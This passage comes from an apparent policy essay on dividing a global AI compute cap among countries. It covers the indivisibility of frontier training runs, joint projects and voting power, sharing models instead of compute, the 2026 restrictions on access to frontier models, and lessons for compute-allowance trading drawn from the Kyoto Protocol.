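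Both budgets are far smaller than the cap of 50 units, which at full speed would cover about 2,700 runs of this size. Under that cap, the roughly 135 countries with more than about 3 million people could each train a frontier model alone. But developers also need compute for experiments and failed attempts. If these took nine times as much compute as the final run, a country would need about 30 million people, which only about 50 countries have. Indivisibility is therefore most serious if governments cap frontier training separately, or if frontier runs become much larger.

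### Saving up, taking turns and drawing lots

A country whose share is too small could save it for several years. Governments could also take turns, or hold a lottery in which a country's chance of winning each run is proportional to its population. The table applies these ideas to the budget of 10²⁷ FLOP. The last column is for a country that trains with its own share right away. It gives the age of the frontier model that the country's model would match, if algorithms improve sixfold a year.

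| | Yearly share, in frontier runs | Years to save for one run | Chance of winning at least one of ten runs a year | Lag if it trains at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.42 | 2.4 | 35% | 6 months |
| Brazil | 0.26 | 3.9 | 23% | 9 months |
| Germany | 0.10 | 9.8 | 10% | 15 months |
| Kenya | 0.07 | 14 | 7% | 18 months |
| Luxembourg | 0.0008 | 1,200 | 0.08% | 4 years |

The EU's carbon market lets companies save unused allowances, which does little harm because it hardly matters in which year a tonne of carbon dioxide is emitted. Letting countries save compute is more dangerous. If every country except India and China saved its share for four years and used all five years' worth in the fifth, the world would use 3.6 times its yearly budget in that year. Saving also fails if frontier training runs grow quickly. After two years a country has two shares, but if the size of a frontier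 run has doubled, it is no closer to having enough for one. If run sizes at least double every year, a country that can't train in the first year will never save enough to do so.

If countries took turns in proportion to population, they would wait as long on average as they would by saving. If each of the UN's 193 members instead had one turn in every cycle, each would wait about 19 years, and Luxembourg would get a turn as often as India. The order would be very hard to negotiate, because an early turn gives a country a lead, and a country that has had its turn has less reason to stay in the treaty.

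The philosopher John Broome argued in 1990 that a lottery can be the fairest way to allocate something indivisible, because it gives people with equal claims an equal chance. Countries' claims are not equal, since some could train a frontier model without a lottery. India's own share covers a training run, so it would have little reason to enter a lottery that gave it a 14 percent chance of winning nothing in a given year. A lottery might still suit smaller countries, if they could accept a rival neighbour winning.

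### What joint projects pool

Pooling shares lets countries train now instead of waiting. According to the UN-based estimates for 2026 in INED's *All countries*, Africa has 19 percent of the world's people and Europe, including Russia, has 9 percent. Under the tighter budget, African governments together could do one training run a year, with almost enough left for a second, while European governments together could not do one.

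Most proposals for joint AI projects are about sharing costs, which is a different problem from having too small a share of a global limit. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) note that the cost of running a model grows with the number of users while the cost of training it does not, so mid-sized countries gain by splitting the cost of training. They projected that a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion by 2028. Under their plan, members could contribute money, compute, data or researchers, and would get access and licensing rights in proportion to their contributions.

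Under a cap, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million if an H100 cost $2 an hour and ran at 40 percent of full speed. Luxembourg could afford that, but its share of the cap would be too small to allow the run.

A coalition of rich countries could have the same difficulty. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. These countries host most of the world's AI compute but have only about 9 percent of its people, so their combined population-based share of the tighter budget would be too small for a single training run.

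Countries already share large investments through CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body. In *The Compute Coalition* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy propose that democracies build AI infrastructure together. In the panel discussion *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (Digital Watch, 2025), Fabro Steibel of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio proposed an alliance modelled on Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries.

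| | What members contribute | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | Money, according to national income | A council in which each member has one vote |
| EuroHPC | Money for particular supercomputers, alongside EU funds | A governing board, which weights votes by contribution for some decisions |
| Compute coalition | Land, electricity, capital and parts of the chip supply chain | Each government for itself, with the United States leading |
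| "Gavi for AI" | Money for joint purchases | Separate groups for finance, technical choices and distribution |

CERN is the closest precedent for countries pooling shares that are too small to use separately, because a particle accelerator can't be divided into useful parts. EuroHPC, Europe's joint supercomputing programme, mostly avoids this problem by dividing time on its machines. Half the time on LUMI, its supercomputer in Finland, is split among the countries that helped fund it, in proportion to their contributions, so they don't have to agree on a single project. But a frontier training run would take over a whole machine, and other researchers would have to wait. On JUPITER, its supercomputer in Germany, which has 24,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take seven weeks at full speed and perhaps four months in practice, if each chip matched an H100.

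Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a loose, informal network in which Canada, for instance, would offer hydroelectric power and Australia solar power. They expect the countries that contribute most to have the most leverage. But they note that a Microsoft data centre in Kenya would still be largely foreign-operated, and that the host would not automatically control the models trained there. A member could therefore supply the land and electricity for a frontier training run and have no vote on what happens to the model.

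Gavi's joint purchasing works for vaccines because a shipment can be divided into doses. Joint purchasing could also get universities and hospitals cheaper chips, but sharing the chips out would break up the cluster that a frontier run needs. The sums committed so far are also small. A Canadian official on the panel described a $10 million commitment, made with Britain, to an "equal compute network". That would buy about 330 H100s at $30,000 each, and they would need nine and a half years at full speed to finish the run.

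### Equal contributions and unequal influence

Suppose four countries have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and a joint run needs 60. Each country's influence depends on whether the others can reach 60 without it. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a way to measure this in 1954. In the Shapley-Shubik index, the countries add their shares one at a time, in every possible order, and a country's power is the percentage of orders in which its share is the one that brings the total to at least 60.

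Four countries can be arranged in 24 orders. The country with 40 is decisive in ten of them, the countries with 30 and 20 in six each, and the country with 10 in two. The table gives these results as percentages, along with those for larger runs.

| Run needs | Power of the country with 40 | With 30 | With 20 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 41.7% | 25% | 25% | 8.3% |
| 65 | 58.3% | 25% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
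| 90 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 100 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If the shares are proportional to population, every person in the project contributes the same amount. Yet when the run needs 60, a person in the country with 20 has one and a half times as much influence as a person in the country with 30. Raising the requirement to 65 cuts the power of the country with 20 by two-thirds, although its contribution hasn't changed. A more ambitious model or a better algorithm could therefore shift power among the project's countries.

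The zero in the table has a precedent. Until 1973, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of the European Economic Community, and decisions by weighted vote needed 12. The other five members each had an even number of votes, so no combination of them could total exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never be decisive.

The index treats every order of joining as equally likely, although allies would join each other first. It also leaves out chips and expertise, which could give a country with a small allowance a lot of bargaining power.

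Members would still need a voting rule for decisions about the finished model. According to *Lit review of some international organisations*, early international bodies required unanimity. Technical unions then adopted majority voting, and commodity organisations adopted weighted voting after the First World War. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also weight votes.

Forethought proposes weighting votes by investment and giving the United States 52 percent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, and every other member would score zero on the voting-power index. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could block these but not pass them alone, and any four other founders could also block them. Forethought defends the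 52 percent as necessary to get the United States to join, which is realistic when it has most of the chips. That share would be harder to defend if the scarce contribution were population-based allowances instead of chips.

In *Compute as Power*, Connerly (2026) reports a similar worry from a conference on sharing compute in the global South, that pooling may not reduce inequality if the largest contributors dictate how members use the compute. Giving each country one vote creates the opposite problem, because members that supplied few of the allowances could outvote those that supplied most of them. Most EU laws need the support of at least 55 percent of member countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A similar double majority would probably suit a joint training run better than control by the largest contributors or one vote per country.

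### Custody of the model and members who leave

Votes matter little if one member can take the model. A finished model is a file that can be copied, and the country hosting the data centre where it is trained could seize the site. Forethought proposes encrypting the model, if technically feasible, and giving each founder a part, so that unlocking it would require agreement from six of the nine founders. All the founders would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Even if the encryption works, chips normally need the unlocked model in memory to answer questions, so this protects the stored copy better than the one in use.

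*Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, proposes a joint project that would restrict access to its models as they become more dangerous. It would publish its safer models, license riskier ones to approved companies, and run the most dangerous ones itself, offering them only as a service. Members could use those models without holding copies, which would also make it easier to deal with a member that leaves.

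A country that left a joint AI project might take a copy of the model, and would certainly take researchers who knew how to build another. When Spain left CERN in 1969, before rejoining in 1983, it could not take any of the accelerators. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* lists the return of scientists to their home countries, where they spread what they have learned, as one of CERN's strengths. In a frontier AI project, returning scientists could also spread secrets.

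Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal. CFG would let members suspend a country's voting rights, restrict its access to sensitive technology or expel it, but a country that leaves by choice may expect something in return for what it paid. Britain had put about £1.2 billion into the EU's Galileo satellites, but when it left the EU, it lost access to their encrypted government signal and got no refund.

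A fair agreement could let a departing country use the models it helped train for a few more years, as a service, without giving it a copy. It should also commit each country's allowance until the training run ends. Otherwise, if the countries with 40 and 20 pool exactly the 60 needed, either could stop the run by leaving, or threaten to leave to get better terms. If all four countries join, any one of them can leave and the others will still have enough.

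### What a smaller run is worth

Countries would need none of these arrangements if smaller runs were nearly as useful. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that France and Canada already have companies, Mistral and Cohere, that train and release general-purpose models with less compute than the frontier developers use. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, half the compute for a frontier run is enough to match a frontier model from about five months earlier. Germany's share would put it 15 months behind, as the table of waits shows, while accumulating enough compute for a full run would take almost ten years. These lags assume that every country can use the newest algorithms. If algorithms improved only threefold a year, the lags would be about 60 percent longer.

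Indivisibility is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how the model is used. A crop-advice tool built on 18-month-old technology would probably serve Kenyan farmers almost as well as one built on the latest model, but a cyber defence team might need something newer. Abecassis and colleagues say that investment in a joint project is "not all-or-nothing", because even a project that fell short of the frontier would train researchers and produce useful data. But they maintain that only a frontier-competitive model would end the project's members' dependence on American or Chinese suppliers.

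The case for pooling is therefore strongest for countries that need a frontier model and can't trust a foreign supplier to keep providing one. A country that only needs to use such a model could settle for guaranteed access instead of part ownership.

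## Sharing the models instead of the compute

Governments could also leave frontier training to a few developers and share the finished models, instead of dividing the compute. This would make sense if countries mainly want to use good models and don't mind who trains them.

### Why one training run could serve everyone

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. A trained model is non-rival because it is a file of weights, the final values of its parameters, which any number of people can copy. Inference, or running the model, is rival because a chip answering a question in Lagos has less capacity for one in Lima.

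*China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, stopped taking new subscribers in July 2026, three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model, because it had too few chips to serve them. Moonshot still planned to publish the model's weights that month, which would let other companies run it on their own chips.

Most of what people make by burning fossil fuels is rival. Steel in a bridge in Chongqing can't also hold up a bridge in Chad, so Chad has to emit carbon dioxide or import steel. For AI, non-rivalry supports an argument against equal shares of training compute:

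1. People want what a model can do, and the training run is only a means to it.
2. The weights are non-rival, so one run can supply 190 countries as easily as one.
3. Splitting the same compute among many countries would produce weaker models that mostly duplicate one another.
4. Governments should therefore equalise access to models and let training happen wherever it is cheapest and safest.

As an example of the third step, if 190 countries split 10²⁶ FLOP equally, each would get about 5 × 10²³. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, each country could train a model about as good as the best ones of three years earlier. A single run using all the compute would instead produce one frontier model for all of them to share.

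However, the argument covers only training. A compute budget also includes the chips that run models, and countries would still have to divide those. Even Luxembourg's equal share of the illustrative cap, about 700 H100-equivalents, could run a frontier model. Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. At one byte per parameter, it would fill the memory of about 38 H100s. Luxembourg could run perhaps a dozen copies and still have memory left for users' conversations.

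### What a national share is good for

The first step of the argument is the most doubtful, because governments may want to train models for reasons other than using them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three motives for sharing the benefits of AI: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the foreign policy of the countries that lead in AI. Those countries could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money that AI earns.

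Countries can get most of the growth from AI through access to models, without building their own. Dennis and colleagues think that most people can almost certainly benefit from AI without building their own systems, and that markets may spread much of the benefit without any treaty. But they note that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, cites a UN estimate that only about 5 percent of people use AI in many low-income countries, compared with two-thirds or more in rich ones.

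Price is another barrier. The essay *Artificial Intelligence for the few* applies to ChatGPT a UN benchmark that broadband should cost no more than 2 percent of average income. By that standard, the $20 monthly subscription is affordable only where average income is at least $12,000 a year. A year of the $200 monthly subscription would cost more than the average annual income in Uganda or Pakistan.

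Self-determination is harder to achieve through access to shared models. No foreign supplier can switch off a model that a country trained and runs itself, although the country will need replacement chips after a few years. A country that trains its own model can also choose the model's languages and how it handles political questions.

But a country that can download someone else's weights can control a model's languages and values without doing a frontier run. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to answer questions on subjects that China censors. Adapting a small model to Quechua, as in the earlier example, takes very little compute. A paid service usually allows much less modification than downloaded weights do.

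Building local skills is a better reason for a country to want a share of the compute. Engineers who only send questions to a foreign model don't learn how to train one, and the best of them may leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. A research centre that adapts open models would keep some of this expertise at home and use far less compute than a frontier training run.

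Payments could replace some of the income a country loses by not having its own AI industry. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit in advance to donating part of any extraordinarily large profits. But rich countries have often failed to deliver the aid they promised. In 2023, only five of 31 donor countries met the UN target of giving 0.7 percent of national income as aid.

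Access also provides very little bargaining power. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) warns that sharing "may mirror dependency" and points to its poor record in global health, where countries that supply genetic material often don't get the medicines developed from it. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO), because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. This led to a 2011 agreement under which manufacturers promise the WHO a share of the vaccines they make in a flu pandemic. Indonesia had leverage because it could withhold something vaccine makers needed.

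A country that only receives AI models has nothing similar to withhold. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India might use access to its market as leverage instead, since it is OpenAI's second largest, but Malawi's market is too small for that.

The motives can also conflict. Dennis and colleagues suggest that leading countries could offer access in return for compliance with safety rules, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology under its "Atoms for Peace" programme in the 1950s. That would give poorer countries a reason to join a treaty, and it might discourage rivals from racing by reducing what they would lose by coming second. But the offer can enforce the rules only if the supplier can withdraw access from countries that break them, and the supplier could use the same threat to demand support on trade or in a UN vote.

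### How secure access has been

In 2026 both a company and a government restricted access to frontier models. In April Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model could find flaws in software. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that there were roughly 200 of these organisations, including the US government.

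The government went much further in June. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 for all customers the same day. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but objected that other public models could find the same minor flaws.

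The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model. The controls also applied to allies. The EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access, while some early American testers, including the security company Dragos, kept the preview version.

American companies were also the first to regain access. After two weeks, Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" US firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Wider access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

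The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so it mattered mainly for uses that need the newest model, such as cyber defence.

The US rules on access to frontier models are still unclear. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), based on a CNBC report, cited two people who said the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases. By October the administration had a framework for such releases but hadn't published it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

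Rented compute is just as easy to withdraw. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad, but the US rule of November 2026 now restricts this. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the rule's closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. Dennis and colleagues list a donor's ability to adjust or withdraw cloud compute as needed among its advantages, but for the recipient this is the main drawback.

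### How far behind open models are

Some developers publish their models' weights, and nobody can withdraw weights that a country has already downloaded. These open-weight models are now close to the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach an open model's score on a capability index.

On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

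The gap may be wider in practice. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to tests they have seen, which may explain the difference. Raschka also cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they haven't released.

Even a model eight to ten months behind the frontier is better than what most countries could train themselves. In the earlier example with a global budget of 10²⁷ FLOP, Germany's own share would put it about 15 months behind the frontier, and Kenya's share would put it about 18 months behind. Either country could do better by downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro, and would pay nothing for the training.

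But future models may not be available to download. Moonshot could decide to keep its next model private, or the Chinese government could forbid publication. American controls on remote compute might also slow the Chinese companies that now publish the best open models. If a global limit stopped the most capable models from improving, open models could catch up within months. But governments worried enough to limit AI might also stop developers from publishing the most capable weights.

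### Service, quota or download

A paid service is the simplest form of access. Under a guaranteed quota, a treaty would require suppliers to provide a fixed amount of inference. With downloadable weights, each country would run the model itself. The paid-service prices come from *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), and the chip cost assumes $30,000 per H100.

| | Cost to the user country | Who can withdraw it | Safety |
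|---|---|---|---|
| Paid service | For Kimi K3.1 Pro, $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output; twice that for Claude Opus 5.5 | The supplier or its government, within hours | The supplier can monitor use, improve safeguards and block users |
| Guaranteed quota | Little or nothing, if suppliers provide the chips | The same, but only by breaking the treaty | Same as a paid service |
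| Downloadable weights | About $1.2 million of chips for one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, plus electricity and staff | Nobody, though the developer can stop publishing new models | Nobody can recall the weights, and users can remove the safeguards |

Running a downloaded model is cheaper for a country than it looks. Renting 40 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost about $700,000 a year. At Moonshot's price, the same money would buy 70 billion output tokens, or about 1,200 a year for each person in Kenya. A government that expected much heavier use would probably save money by running the model itself. The larger obstacle may be finding engineers to keep it running.

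A quota could reach people who can't afford a paid service. Suppose a treaty reserved 5 of the 50 units for people outside the United States and China, or one H100-equivalent for about every 7,600 people. If the chips ran at a twentieth of full speed and the model used 300 billion parameters for each token, each person would get about 950 tokens a day, or roughly 700 words. That is enough for a few questions about a sick child or a school assignment, but far too little for a company whose AI agents write software all day.

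Such a quota would also be much easier for the US government to accept than equal shares of compute. If American companies supplied all 5 units from the 36 that the United States would keep under grandfathering, it would still have 31 for other uses. Equal shares per person would leave it with 2.1.

The difficulty is making suppliers honour the quota when it matters most. In March 2021, during a surge of COVID-19 at home, India held back exports of vaccines that the global sharing scheme COVAX was counting on. A government could likewise hold back inference during a cyberattack. Splitting the quota between American and Chinese suppliers would help, because a country would lose all access only if both governments cut it off. Placing the chips in the recipient country would help less if the supplier could still disable the model remotely.

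Most countries would probably do best with a quota of frontier inference and an older downloaded model as a backup. The quota would provide the newest capabilities under the supplier's safeguards, and the backup would keep schools and clinics running if the supplier withdrew. Ereli similarly argues that middle powers should build facilities to run models and adapt them to local needs instead of trying to control every stage of AI production.

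### Equal access and unequal control

Even if everyone had the same access to AI models, the countries that train them would still have more power over them. Those countries would decide which abilities to develop and could use new models first. Ereli therefore distinguishes the ability to use AI from the power to produce it. People in a country may be able to use AI while their government has no influence over how it is built or whether a supplier can take it away.

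Equal access would also leave control over risk unequal. A country with a generous inference quota would have no more say over a dangerous training run in California or Beijing. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing governance as well as benefits, and cite a UN count of participation in seven recent international AI initiatives. The G7 countries took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none. A treaty could give those 118 countries votes on when developers may train more capable models and when a supplier may cut off access. The leading countries would keep their compute but would be less free to issue orders like the one Anthropic received in June.

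## Letting countries trade their allowances

A country that would rather use foreign models than train its own could sell its compute allowance and spend the money on access. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited the emissions of industrialised countries, let governments sell their carbon allowances in the same way. Trading would make equal shares per person much easier for the United States to accept, because American companies could buy the allowances their country didn't receive. But it would also leave much of the world's compute with the companies that have it now.

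### Who pays and who uses

Under cap-and-trade, every user of a capped resource must hand in one allowance for each unit used, and anyone with spare allowances may sell them.

Economists like this arrangement because it separates fairness from efficiency. Suppose running a chip for a year is worth $40,000 to a company in Ohio and $15,000 to one in Ghana. If the Ghanaian company holds the only allowance, it can sell the allowance to the Ohio company for $25,000, and both gain. If the Ohio company holds the allowance from the start, it keeps it. The chip runs in Ohio either way, and the initial allocation determines only whether the Ghanaian company receives $25,000. The economist David Montgomery proved a general version of this result for pollution licences in 1972, assuming a competitive market in which trading costs little.

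Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, derive the same separation for AI companies. In their model, a company that performs *x* operations gets better results as *x* grows, at a rate set by a number *k*, and pays a cost *a* for each operation. If allowances sell at a price *b* per operation, the company does best with

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

With *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.01, a company uses 10 units when there is no market (*b* = 0) and about 7.1 when *b* is also 0.01. The company's free allowance doesn't appear in the formula, so it would use 7.1 units whether it had an allowance of 12 and sold 4.9 or had an allowance of 5 and bought 2.1. The model takes the price as given, so it can't predict how expensive a particular cap would make compute.

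### A market for inference

Bornstein and Bedi go on to propose a real market, whose purpose is to save energy and help smaller companies compete. Large AI companies would receive free allowances each year for the compute they use to serve customers. They could sell these allowances or save them for later years, and would face harsh penalties for exceeding them. The allocation rule comes from carbon markets:

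allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company performs for customers, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but regulators could raise it for a company that uses clean electricity or lower it for one that abuses a monopoly. Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of inference. One needs 80 percent of the benchmark power, so its allowance covers 125 units and it can sell the allowance for the 25 it doesn't perform. The other needs 125 percent, so its allowance covers 80 units and it must buy allowance for the remaining 20.

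Bornstein and Bedi reject equal allowances for all companies, because OpenAI would have to turn customers away if it got the same allowance as a small company such as Harvey AI. They also reject charging for the initial allowances, because companies might move to countries without a cap.

The formula would be a poor way to divide a global safety limit. It is close to grandfathering with a bonus for efficiency, and a country without AI companies would get nothing. The total also isn't really fixed, because allowances grow with each company's output. Bornstein and Bedi leave training uncapped because they fear a limit on all development would harm research. Companies could then move chips from customers to training, which is the opposite of what Dean and Larsen want from pacing.

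### Kyoto's hot air

Under the Kyoto Protocol, each industrialised country received allowances for 2008 to 2012, and each allowance covered one tonne of emissions. For most countries, the number of allowances was five times a set percentage of the country's 1990 emissions. That percentage was 100 for Russia and Ukraine.

Their economies collapsed after 1990. Russian emissions in 2007 were 34 percent below the 1990 level, according to FIIA (2017), a research institute in Helsinki. Negotiators knew in 1997 that emissions had already fallen. Russia ratified the treaty because of the 1990 baseline, as Aldrich and Koerner (2012) explain in *Unveiling Assigned Amount Unit (AAU) Trades*. After the United States refused to join, the treaty couldn't take effect without Russia. Critics called the surplus allowances hot air because nobody had cut emissions to earn them, but they were in effect part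 of what it took to bring the treaty into force.

Point Carbon's *Carry-over of AAUs from CP1 to CP2* (2012) estimated the total surplus, including some built up by western European countries, at 13.1 billion tonnes. Russia held 5.9 billion and Ukraine 2.6 billion. The countries still short of allowances needed only 11.5 million, less than a thousandth of the surplus. Using final data, *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) estimated hot air at 2.2 billion tonnes a year, nearly as much as the 2.4 billion by which the countries together beat their targets. Only nine of the 36 full participants emitted more than their own targets allowed.

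Governments sold few of their surplus allowances. By September 2012 they had sold 314 million in 56 deals. Japanese companies bought 37 percent of these, and the governments of Japan and Spain were the next largest buyers. The Czech Republic sold a third of the total, followed by Estonia and Ukraine, while Russia sold none. The price fell from about €14 in 2008 to less than €2 in mid-2012.

Buyers wanted sellers to spend the proceeds on environmental projects, but the treaty didn't require it, and Hungary at one point announced that it might use the money to deal with a budget crisis. Some sellers also got poor prices. Slovakia sold 15 million allowances at €5.05 each to Interblue, a newly created company that resold them for €8 or more, a margin of at least €44 million.

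Much more of the surplus left through Joint Implementation, which let countries sell credits for particular projects, such as repairing leaky gas pipes. The host country had to cancel one allowance for every credit it issued, so if a project hadn't really reduced emissions, the host would have to make up the difference elsewhere. That safeguard failed in countries with billions of spare allowances, because they could cancel some and still have enough to cover their emissions.

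Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, examined a random sample of 60 projects to see whether they would have gone ahead without the credits. The projects' claims that they needed the credits were implausible for 73 percent of the credits and questionable for another 12 percent. The largest category of projects, with 26 percent of all credits, removed coal from Ukrainian waste heaps to prevent fires. Almost all these projects had begun at least four years before they were registered, and their figures implied that they produced about 30 percent of Ukraine's coal. Zhezherin told the BBC that it "was like printing money" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, *How carbon credit scheme resulted in even more greenhouse gas emissions*).

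Kollmuss and colleagues conclude that about three-quarters of the 872 million credits were unlikely to represent real reductions, and that the scheme may have raised world emissions by about 600 million tonnes. They acknowledge that their judgments about individual projects are subjective. A surplus of allowances didn't always lead to bad credits. Poland had the third-largest surplus, and they rated 70 percent of its credits highly. But host countries approved 97 percent of all credits without international oversight, so a government with spare allowances could issue worthless credits.

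### Closing the loophole

In Doha in 2012, governments let countries keep their surplus Kyoto allowances but restricted their use. *Doha decisions on the Kyoto surplus explained* (Kollmuss, 2013) sets out the rules for 2013 to 2020. A country could buy old allowances only up to 2 percent of its original allocation. Countries without a new target, such as Russia, couldn't sell to countries that had one.

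A further rule cancelled new allowances above eight times a country's average yearly emissions in 2008 to 2010. Suppose a country emitted 1,500 tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 80 percent of that level. It would start with 1,500 × 0.8 × 8, or 9,600 allowances. If it emitted an average of 1,000 tonnes a year in 2008 to 2010, it would keep 8,000 and lose 1,600. Kollmuss expected the rule to cancel 3.6 billion allowances in all and turn a projected surplus of 2.7 billion into a shortage of 2.2 billion.

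A footnote to the treaty amendment, printed in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013), records Ukraine's objection to cancelling any of what it called "legitimately acquired sovereign property". Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine indicated that they might not ratify the amendment. The Dutch environment agency PBL had warned earlier that cancelling Russia's surplus against its will might drive Russia out of the climate treaty. The EU had the rule applied to its members as a group, which spared them from cancelling about 2.7 billion allowances.

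Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain voluntarily agreed to cancel 634.9 million surplus allowances, according to the Government of Sweden's *Five EU Member States decide to cancel surplus of Kyoto Protocol units* (2015). But Carbon Market Watch's *Empty targets* (2019) still counted 14.1 billion surplus allowances from the first period, and warned that easy targets under the Paris Agreement could create another 18.7 to 28.3 billion tonnes of hot air.

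In Glasgow in 2021, governments barred countries from carrying units over from one pledge period to the next (A&O Shearman, *The Paris Rulebook after COP26*). They made an exception for some old credits from projects in developing countries registered since 2013 (Clifford Chance, *COP26 Article 6 rulebook for the new global carbon market agreed*, 2021).

### Trading in the 100-unit example

Equal shares of compute would create an immediate surplus. Under the illustrative cap of 50 units, the rest of the world would receive 39.3 units but now uses only 18. In the table's scenario, China buys just enough to keep its present use and the United States buys the remaining surplus.

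| | Present use | Equal share | Use without trade | Use with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 22.0 |
| China | 10 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| Rest of the world | 18 | 39.3 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| World | 100 | 50 | 28.7 | 50.0 |

Trade puts 21.3 surplus units to use, which raises the world total by 74 percent without breaking the cap of 50. Governments have no reason to object if they are confident that 50 units are safe, and Aldrich and Koerner note that an economist could defend Kyoto's trades in the same way. But trade is a problem if governments accepted that cap because they expected much of it to go unused.

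The sellers would earn a useful but not enormous sum. Suppose the cap tripled the price of renting an H100 from $2 to $6 an hour, and the extra $4 was the price of the allowance. An allowance for one chip would then cost about $35,000 a year. The 21.3 units represent about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, so they would bring in $128 billion a year, or $20 for each person in the selling countries. The United States would pay $119 billion of this, roughly 0.4 percent of its GDP, and would have to cut its use by 69 percent instead of 97 percent.

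Americans, who are 4.2 percent of the world's people, would then use 44 percent of its compute. Frontier companies would probably outbid other buyers for most of that compute. The 19.9 units that the United States bought could perform more than a thousand runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each in a year at full speed.

This surplus, unlike Kyoto's, might not last. If use in the rest of the world grew 3.3-fold a year, those countries would need all their allowances within about eight months. Growth would probably be slower, but a government that sold its allowances for ten years could still run short of compute long before the contract ended.

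### When it matters who buys

Carbon trading works partly because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. But how dangerous a chip is depends on who uses it, and in a market the allowances go to the highest bidder, who may not be the safest. A developer that spends less on safety testing has more money to bid with.

Governments may also bid to gain a strategic lead or to stop a rival from gaining one. Suppose an extra unit would earn $10 billion for either the United States or China, and each government would count the other getting it as a $15 billion loss. Each would then pay up to $25 billion for the unit. At that price, both the winner and the loser are $15 billion worse off than if nobody had bought it.

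In a 1996 article, "How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons", the economists Philippe Jehiel, Benny Moldovanu and Ennio Stacchetti showed that when such a sale would harm the losing bidders enough, the seller does best by collecting payments from the bidders and selling to nobody. In the example, both governments would gain if each paid the seller $12.5 billion to leave the unit unused. These payments would improve safety and the seller's budget, but a government could also demand them by threatening to sell to the other side.

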